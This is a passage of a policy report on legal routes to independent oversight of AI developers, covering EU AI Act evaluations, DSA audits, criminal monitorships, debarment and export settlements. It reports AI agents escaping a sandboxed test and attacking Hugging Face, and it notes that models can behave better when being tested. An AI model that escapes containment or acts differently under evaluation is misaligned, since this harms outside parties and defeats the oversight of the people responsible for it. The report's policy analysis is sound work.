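Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes a further protection, which the Act borrows from the EU's rules on product safety checks. Under those rules, an authority must give its exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least 10 working days to respond before deciding. In urgent cases, it can act before the company responds.

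Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, on condition that they don't share it with the company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

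A provider could also ask the EU courts to annul the decision ordering access. The challenge would not automatically suspend the order, so the provider would have to persuade a judge to suspend it in the meantime. A dispute over access could delay an evaluation by months, even if the Commission eventually won.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to explain how providers can meet their duties. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

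Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. A signatory can still face an evaluation or a fine, though the fine would be for breaching the Act, not the Code.

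The safety chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to running its own tests. The signatory can skip the outside testing if it can show that the new model is no riskier than one already fully assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards.

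The provider chooses the evaluators before release, much as it chooses its auditor in Illinois. But the Code's evaluators test the model's dangerous abilities, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the provider followed its own framework. The Commission receives any available reports from the evaluators as part of the provider's safety report on the model. It could compare those reports with the provider's claims and order its own evaluation if they don't match.

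In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act requires outside testing of very capable models, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Act's text is less clear, because Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it, and a recital accepts "internal or independent external testing". OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly rely on this ambiguity after signing the Code, but Meta could.

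### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

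Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a model's provider. Companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, according to Mondaq. Article 91 does not give a model's provider that option.

The Commission's public statements soon became sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would need such environments to use its powers fully, since a company will not want to send its model weights to an office that cannot protect them.

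In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's response to the agent attacks as the first real test of the rules. Other outlets wrote that the AI Office was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably overstated the legal position. On 9 November, Virkkunen told reporters that information requests always come first and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

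By then every company had answered the August safety questions, and the AI Office was studying the replies. On 6 November it had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. If so, the Commission will need someone who can examine the systems, because better answers to written questions won't be enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on recent incidents.

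#### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies to the Hugging Face attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

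A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles. The official's view is sensible as policy but hard to find in the text, where the exclusion depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, not on whether the model has escaped.

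The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies to providers of models covered by the Act, so a court might apply it to the development of a model that is later sold and not to a research model that never is. The Commission would have an easier case if it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, provided OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

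### Annual audits of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other digital services. It was the first AI chatbot to receive the label, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

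From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that the service creates for minors, users' health, elections, fundamental rights and public security. An independent auditor must check its compliance every year. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says the audit tests whether the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. If OpenAI follows the same timetable as the first platforms, its auditor will finish the first report around January 2028.

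OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, but the DSA's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. The auditor must not sell OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can serve for no more than 10 years in a row. OpenAI must give the auditor access to its premises and relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions. If the audit is not fully positive, OpenAI has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain what it will do instead. The Commission receives the audit report, and the public gets a version that may leave out confidential material.

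The audit is limited in what it can examine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) applies the DSA duties to ChatGPT's search function, which is used by only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, and leaves many questions to the Commission's supervision. An auditor could reasonably ask whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to a teenager who uses search, but would have little basis for examining an unreleased model in a hacking test.

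The DSA also gives the Commission stronger powers of ongoing supervision than the AI Act does. The Commission can interview people who agree to talk, inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. It can appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance, without first finding a violation. After finding certain violations, it can require an action plan that includes a further independent audit of the fixes. An expert who monitored ChatGPT's compliance for the Commission on an ongoing basis would be very close to an independent monitor, though again for the service and not for OpenAI's research.

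### One evaluation or continuing oversight?

| European power | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider examines | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act evaluation | The Commission | A model's systemic risks or the provider's compliance | Until the evaluation ends; the Commission can order another |
| Code of Practice evaluation | The provider, for tests before release | A model's dangerous abilities | Recurs with new models, subject to exceptions |
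| DSA audit | The provider | The designated service | Every year while the designation lasts |
| DSA monitoring | The Commission | The designated service | As long as the Commission needs |

The AI Act's evaluation is a one-off inspection that the Commission can repeat. It offers the deepest technical access of any power on this list, but the expert leaves when the evaluation ends. The implementing regulation does allow for more continuous monitoring, since it lets the Commission decide the method and duration when a provider shares information in "real or near real-time". If the Commission used Article 91 to demand a live feed of containment alerts from OpenAI's tests, it could notice an escape within hours. A provider would probably object that Article 91 covers information necessary to assess compliance, not permanent surveillance.

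Binding commitments would avoid that argument, because the provider would have agreed to the feed and to the person monitoring it. The Commission has not yet announced any under the AI Act. It would first have to convince a developer that refusing would probably lead to a large fine or the loss of the European market. As of early December, the furthest step it had publicly taken was to ask questions.

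## Could criminal charges or exclusion from federal contracts lead to a monitor?

Either could, and BP faced both after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The resulting settlements created four outside review posts at the company. An AI developer is more likely to face criminal charges for lying about a dangerous incident than for the incident itself, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended what an AI agent did. Exclusion from federal contracts does not require a conviction, and an excluded company can often regain eligibility by accepting an outside reviewer. But there was no public sign that the Pentagon offered such a deal when it excluded Anthropic in 2026.

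### Crimes a developer could commit

Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy and other crimes, paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and accepted a monitor for three years. An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by sending a government evaluator a specially tuned model and then selling a more dangerous one.

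AI models can also behave better during tests without anyone training them to. That alone would not make the developer guilty of fraud. Prosecutors would have a much better case if employees knew about it and still told the government that the results were reliable.

A company can commit a crime by making a false statement to the federal government, even if it did not have to say anything. The offence is knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement on a matter within a federal body's jurisdiction. A developer that volunteers safety results to a federal agency could therefore commit a crime by falsifying them.

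Obstruction is probably the most realistic charge. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the theft from the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. Uber signed a non-prosecution agreement that did not require a monitor. The FTC is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, so an employee who hid or destroyed records of those incidents could face a similar charge.

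The attack on Hugging Face would most naturally fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the Act's hacking offences generally require someone to intentionally break into or damage a computer.

### Whose intent counts when an agent acts alone?

Under federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee or other agent commits it as part of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. An AI agent is software, and American courts have not treated software as capable of having a guilty mind.

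Prosecutors would therefore have to find a person who had the necessary intent. If an engineer had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, the engineer would be guilty, because the law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. OpenAI would probably be guilty too. But OpenAI set its agents to find weaknesses inside a sandbox, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted them to leave it.

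Prosecutors could also try to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. At OpenAI, one team noticed some of the agents' unusual activity in May, and other staff dealt with an alert in June. Their knowledge together might show that the company knew its containment was failing. It is much weaker evidence that the company intended a break-in at another firm, and courts have been reluctant to infer intent from employees' combined knowledge.

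Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge, but only if someone believed that a fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An on-call engineer who misjudges an alert, however carelessly, does not meet that standard, but a manager who had the alerts switched off so that nobody would learn where the agents were going might. Prosecutors would also have a stronger case after a repeat incident, since a company that reran a test knowing its agents would almost certainly escape could hardly claim that it didn't expect them to.

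According to EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), BP's convictions over Deepwater Horizon included 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, one for each worker who died. That crime requires only negligence, so lack of intent was no defense. Congress has also made some negligent pollution a crime, but not negligently losing control of an AI agent.

### Florida's criminal investigation

On 9 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI over possible links between ChatGPT and self-harm among minors, and over the chatbot's possible use by the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI promised to cooperate (CBS News, *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*). Later that month, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation after the accused gunman's conversation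 with ChatGPT came to light (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

To convict OpenAI of helping the gunman, Florida would normally have to show that someone at the company meant to help. In September, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reported that Uthmeier also wanted a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. This suggests that he has doubts about existing law, though he may simply want clearer or heavier penalties. Meanwhile, he has continued his civil suit with a new filing aimed at stopping OpenAI's development work, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

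As far as public reporting up to 4 December 2026 shows, Florida has not charged OpenAI, and no federal prosecutor has confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Federal grand juries work in secret, so a federal investigation could be under way without the public knowing.

Even if Florida won a conviction, a monitor would probably oversee only how ChatGPT responds to users who talk about violence and when OpenAI contacts the police.

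### From a criminal charge to a monitor

Prosecutors can require a monitor in a deferred prosecution agreement or a plea deal, and a judge can require one as a condition of probation. Prosecutors can also resolve a case without a monitor, as they did in January 2021 with Boeing's criminal case over the 737 MAX. They charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration, because two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software, but suspended the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement. They did not ask for a monitor, partly because they found that the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not taken part.

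In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. A judge rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the two sides planned to choose the monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department abandoned the guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge criticised this outcome but dismissed the charge.

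Boeing employees misled a federal agency about what a piece of software did, and the case ended without a monitor even after two fatal crashes. This is a discouraging precedent for AI safety, because an AI developer might commit a similar crime.

A judge has more control after a conviction. Corporate probation for a federal felony can last up to five years, and the conditions can include a monitor. PG&E, California's largest utility, was sentenced to five years' probation with a monitor in 2017 for breaking pipeline-safety rules and obstructing the investigation of a gas explosion that killed eight people. The fine was only $3 million, but the judge later added wildfire prevention to the terms of probation, and the monitor's team inspected trees near power lines.

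The monitoring did not prevent further disasters. While on probation, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire started by its equipment, and the judge wrote when probation ended that the company remained a menace to California. But the case shows that a judge can widen a monitor's work when a new danger appears. At an AI company, a monitor appointed because of false test results could later examine containment if that became more urgent.

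The Justice Department has also become more reluctant to use monitors, under criteria its Criminal Division issued in May 2025. That year, it also ended some existing monitorships ahead of schedule.

### How exclusion from federal contracts works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, lets an agency exclude a company from new federal contracts by suspending or debarring it. A suspension usually lasts until an investigation or court case ends, while a debarment has a fixed length, generally no more than three years. Both normally apply across the executive branch, but agencies can let existing contracts continue.

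A conviction for fraud, bribery, false statements or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity can lead to debarment. An agency can debar a company without a conviction if it is more likely than not that the company seriously breached a government contract, or knowingly failed to disclose certain crimes connected with one. It can also debar a company for any other conduct serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility". Suspension requires less proof, and an indictment is enough.

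Present responsibility means that the government can trust the company to deal with it honestly and competently now. The regulation lets agencies exclude companies only to protect the government, not to punish them. A company with a terrible record can therefore stay eligible if it has replaced the managers responsible, repaired its controls and cooperated with investigators.

A suspending and debarring official in the agency decides whether to exclude a company after giving it a chance to respond, though in a suspension that chance can come after the exclusion has begun. If the official thinks the company can be trusted under supervision, the two sides can sign an administrative agreement that lets the company keep or regain its eligibility in return for reforms, regular reports and often an outside reviewer. No judge has to approve the agreement, so this could be one of the quickest ways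 to put an independent monitor in a company.

### BP's agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency

On 15 November 2012, prosecutors charged a BP subsidiary over the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), acting for the whole federal government, suspended BP 13 days later. The suspension covered BP's parent company and many of its affiliates. BP challenged the suspension in court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *BP Exploration Production Inc. et al. v. Gina McCarthy, EPA Administrator* describes how business groups supported the lawsuit.

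The subsidiary pleaded guilty in January 2013 and received five years of probation, but the suspension continued. BP and the EPA settled in March 2014 with a five-year administrative agreement, and BP dropped its suit. BP (2014) announced that it could again enter into new contracts with the government.

The plea had already brought in three outsiders. The administrative agreement added a fourth and gave one of the others more to do.

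| Outsider at BP | Created by | Main job | What BP had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety monitor | Guilty plea | Review the safety of deepwater drilling | Adopt the final recommendations |
| Ethics monitor | Guilty plea, with more duties under the EPA agreement | Review ethics and compliance programmes across BP's US businesses | Adopt the final recommendations, with the EPA deciding disputes about the added duties |
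| Third-party auditor | Guilty plea | Check whether BP carried out the plan required by the plea | Carry out any final corrective plan |
| EPA independent auditor | EPA agreement | Check BP's compliance with the EPA agreement every year | Write a plan to correct any failure |

BP proposed at least two candidates for EPA auditor, and the EPA decided which were acceptable. BP then chose one and paid for the work. The auditor could not have a conflict of interest from business ties with BP in the previous five years, and had to certify its independence every year. BP could not use legal privilege to keep the auditor's work secret. The EPA could require BP to replace an auditor who performed badly.

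The auditor worked mostly from documents. The EPA and BP expected the auditor to complete each annual review using BP's reports and certifications, court findings, and the reports of the two monitors, whom the auditor could also interview. If these weren't enough to verify compliance, the auditor could ask for more records. The EPA could also send the auditor to visit sites and interview employees without BP's managers in the room. An auditor at an AI company would need to be able to make such visits and interviews from the start, unless another monitor was already watching the tests.

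The agreement covered much more than BP's government business. It tied senior executives' pay to safety and protected employees who raised concerns. The subsidiary also had to count injuries, overdue safety repairs and "losses of primary containment" (leaks from wells and equipment), and report the figures to its board and the offshore regulator. BP (2016) attached these figures and the auditor's findings to its report for 2015. A developer could easily produce equivalent figures, such as how many agents escaped their test environments, how many alerts went unanswered and how many repairs were late.

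Refusing to adopt the process safety monitor's recommendations, or failing to provide enough money and staff for them, counted as a serious breach. The EPA could then have excluded BP for the breach itself or for the original reasons. This gave the monitor far more influence than one who can only report a refusal to prosecutors.

Critics thought the government had given up too much. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP*, Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, said that BP had been on criminal probation when Deepwater Horizon exploded. Two other BP subsidiaries were in fact on probation then, one for oil spills in Alaska and the other for a fatal refinery explosion in Texas. Neither case involved offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, so a company can be supervised for one danger and still cause a disaster through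 another. BP had no comparable spill during the five years of the new agreement, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that the agreement worked.

### A defence contractor's agreement

Boeing's dispute with the US Air Force involved something closer to ordinary contracting misconduct. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of the company's space units because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of a rival's documents during a competition for rocket launches. The Air Force also took away launches worth about $1 billion. The suspension lasted until March 2005, when Boeing signed an interim administrative agreement, paid $1.9 million towards the Air Force's costs and accepted an outside special compliance officer.

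The Air Force made exceptions during the suspension because it needed some of Boeing's rockets. The Pentagon could face the same problem if it excluded an AI developer whose models it had built into its own systems.

IBM settled much faster, in about a week. In March 2008 the EPA suspended the company from new federal contracts while it investigated IBM's bid for an EPA contract, and the settlement ended the suspension. A company that sells heavily to the government has a strong reason to settle quickly, but a quick deal leaves little time to negotiate detailed outside review.

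### Which AI conduct could lead to exclusion?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. A developer would give the government a strong case for debarment if it lied about a model's test results to win or keep such a contract, or if it knowingly supplied a model without the safeguards its contract required.

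The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because it did not involve a government contract and has not led to a conviction. An official would have to rely on the catch-all ground and argue that a company that cannot control its own agents is not a responsible supplier of AI. That argument seems reasonable, especially if the government was buying similar agents. OpenAI would respond with evidence of its repairs, which is how companies normally show present responsibility. The official could then ask for a monitor to confirm that the repairs worked. This route would require far less proof than a prosecution for computer intrusion.

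The prospect of losing government sales may not be enough to make a developer accept a monitor. Anthropic told investors that government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. At the same share, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than $500 million a year in direct sales. It might prefer that loss to letting an outsider delay its next model.

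The indirect losses could be much larger. Banks and foreign governments may hesitate to buy from a company that the US government considers irresponsible, and investors may ask for a lower share price. The direct effect on other federal contractors would be more limited. They generally may not give a debarred company a sizeable subcontract, but the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which could include many ordinary AI subscriptions.

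### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon used a different set of powers against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's safeguards. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

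President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law.

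#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations separately. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the one made under the second law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

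On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

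On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision had been publicly reported by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion appeared to remain in force. The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

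#### Could a monitor have been an alternative?

The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and a monitor might have been such a measure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send software updates. An outside engineer could have checked each update before it reached a military system and reported any new restriction to the Pentagon.

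The court did not require the Pentagon to try such an alternative. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review. The ruling would make it hard for a developer to insist on monitoring instead of exclusion.

A monitor also could not have settled the main disagreement, because both sides knew what Anthropic's restrictions were and the Pentagon wanted fewer of them. A monitor appointed on the Pentagon's terms would have checked that Claude did not refuse lawful military tasks, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by AI safety oversight.

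Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has confirmed it. The appeals court doubted that the designation had done unusual damage to Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway and later completed a record share offering. The government would have more leverage if a developer depended on federal sales, or if officials offered to lift the exclusion in return for oversight, as the EPA did with BP.

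## Could export-control or foreign-investment settlements lead to one?

Either kind of settlement could lead to a monitor, but the monitor would mainly check who can obtain a developer's technology, not how its models behave. In 2018 the US Commerce Department placed an outsider of its choosing in the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for ten years. Its recent export settlements with American companies have relied much more on the companies' own audits. Foreign-investment agreements can require a monitor even when nobody has broken a rule.

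### How the Commerce Department settles export cases

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have military as well as civilian uses. If BIS concludes that a company has broken its rules, it sends the company a letter setting out the charges it proposes to bring. A company that wants to settle negotiates terms with BIS, and a senior Commerce official then signs an order, which no judge has to approve.

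A typical order combines a penalty with audits of the company's export compliance. Many orders also include a denial of export privileges, which BIS suspends for several years and then waives if the company pays on time, completes the audits and meets any other conditions. Under the 2017 terms in BIS's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, for example, a denial that takes effect bars the company from taking part in any transaction involving controlled goods, software or technology exported from the United States, and bars anyone else from exporting them to it.

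BIS can penalise a company that did not mean to break the law. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, began building machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and sent them to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker under US export restrictions. Its trade staff thought the Korean work made the machines foreign products that needed no licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* calls this a misunderstanding. The company still had to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows, according to BIS (2026).

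If an AI agent copied controlled chip designs to a server in China, BIS could probably seek a civil penalty from the developer without proving that any person intended the copying, which criminal prosecutors would have to prove.

### Why the threat of a denial works

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations, many of them connected with a scheme to supply American technology to Iran. It accepted a suspended denial of export privileges and told BIS that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees involved. On 6 March 2018 it admitted that it had made false statements about 39 of those employees. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) said that ZTE had instead rewarded the illegal activity with bonuses. BIS activated the denial on 15 April, 40 days after the admission.

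The ban stopped American suppliers such as Qualcomm from selling ZTE the parts it needed for its phones and network equipment. Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* (2018) described the ban as, in practice, a death sentence. By June, ZTE had made concessions that few companies facing a lawsuit would make so quickly. It agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its whole board and senior leadership, and accept an outsider chosen by the government.

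Politics weakened the threat, however. On 13 May President Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to help ZTE get back into business, as part of his dealings with China's president. Radical Compliance raised the possibility that he might undermine the new outsider in the same way. An American AI developer with allies in the White House could also expect help, especially if a denial would hurt the country's position in AI.

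A denial would affect an American developer differently from ZTE, which depended on imports from the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy and use chips there without exporting anything. The denial would stop them from sending chips to their foreign data centres, supplying downloadable software abroad or sharing controlled designs with foreign manufacturers. It might not stop foreign customers from using a model that runs on American servers, because BIS has generally treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export. A developer with large foreign data centres would therefore have far more to lose than one that only sells online access. For either, the threat of denial would probably matter more than exclusion from federal contracts, which provide a small share of Anthropic's revenue.

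### Who carried out the audits

Someone unaffiliated with the company conducts an external audit, while the company conducts an internal audit itself. BIS receives the results either way. The main settlements differ sharply in which kind of audit they require.

| Settlement | Conduct | Penalty | Auditor | Number and duration | Suspended denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | 380 violations, including unlicensed supplies to Iran and North Korea | $661 million, with $300 million suspended | External: the monitor from the criminal case, then a consultant whom BIS could reject | Six annual audits | Seven years |
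| ZTE (2018) | False statements to BIS about disciplining staff | $1.761 billion, including $361 million already paid and $400 million suspended | External: the criminal-case monitor, then a coordinator chosen by BIS | Nine audits; coordinator serves ten years | Ten years |
| Seagate (2023) | 429 violations in supplying hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | External for the first audit; the others may be internal | Three audits over four years | Five years |
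| Cadence (2025) | 61 violations, mostly supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95.3 million | Internal | Two annual audits | None |
| Applied Materials (2026) | 56 violations in supplying chipmaking equipment to SMIC | $252.5 million | Internal | Two annual audits | Three years |

#### ZTE's coordinator

ZTE's 2017 auditor was independent, but was normally supposed to let the company report violations first. If the auditor found credible evidence of an unreported violation, it would normally tell ZTE's chief lawyer, and had to tell BIS only if ZTE failed to report the violation within 14 business days. The auditor could choose to go straight to BIS, and had to tell BIS promptly if ZTE refused to provide necessary information.

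The 2018 terms were much stricter. Under the *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, BIS chose a "special compliance coordinator" whom only BIS could remove, and ZTE paid for the coordinator and an expected minimum of six staff. The coordinator reports equally to BIS and ZTE's leadership, every quarter in the first year and at least twice a year after that. If ZTE considers a request too burdensome, BIS makes the final decision.

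The coordinator has full access to employees, records, systems, facilities and technical information related to export compliance. ZTE also agreed not to claim legal privilege over material the coordinator seeks, but the same paragraph preserves the company's privilege in general terms, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

The coordinator is an independent monitor in this report's terms. Fox explains in *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor* that ZTE already had a monitor appointed by the court in its criminal case. The coordinator instead answers to the Commerce Department, which chose Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor. His legal background suited an export case, but an AI developer's coordinator would need engineers on the team.

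The coordinator had more power than any other outsider in these cases, but Radical Compliance pointed out that the assignment covered only export controls, not bribery or other possible misconduct. It also doubted that one person could serve both ZTE and the government.

#### The American companies

BIS says Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million hard drives worth roughly $1.1 billion. Only the first of Seagate's three audits had to be external, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023). BIS decides whether the outside consultant has enough export-control expertise, according to Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations*.

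Cadence and Applied Materials did not have to hire an outsider. They must follow a sample audit programme that BIS publishes and send BIS the results with supporting documents. If their auditors find possible violations, the companies must hand over the relevant export records. BIS can therefore question the findings, but it relies on the companies' own staff to detect violations.

The internal audits are also slow. Applied Materials' first audit covers 2026, but the report isn't due until July 2027, so a violation in January 2026 could take 18 months to appear in it. The schedule was somewhat faster in a smaller case, where BIS gave the equipment maker Coastal nine months to complete an internal audit and share the results, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

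The size of the penalty did not determine whether BIS required an outsider. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum and still audits itself. ZTE received the coordinator after lying to BIS while on probation, so dishonesty may have mattered most, although ZTE was also a Chinese company with state ties. An American AI developer that was honest with BIS when settling a first case would probably get internal audits. It would face a much greater risk of a monitor if it then misled BIS about fixing its violations.

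### What could an AI developer violate today?

The rule that dealt most directly with AI models is no longer enforced. In January 2025 BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world and created the first export control on model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The older controls on chips continued.

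#### Chips and remote computing

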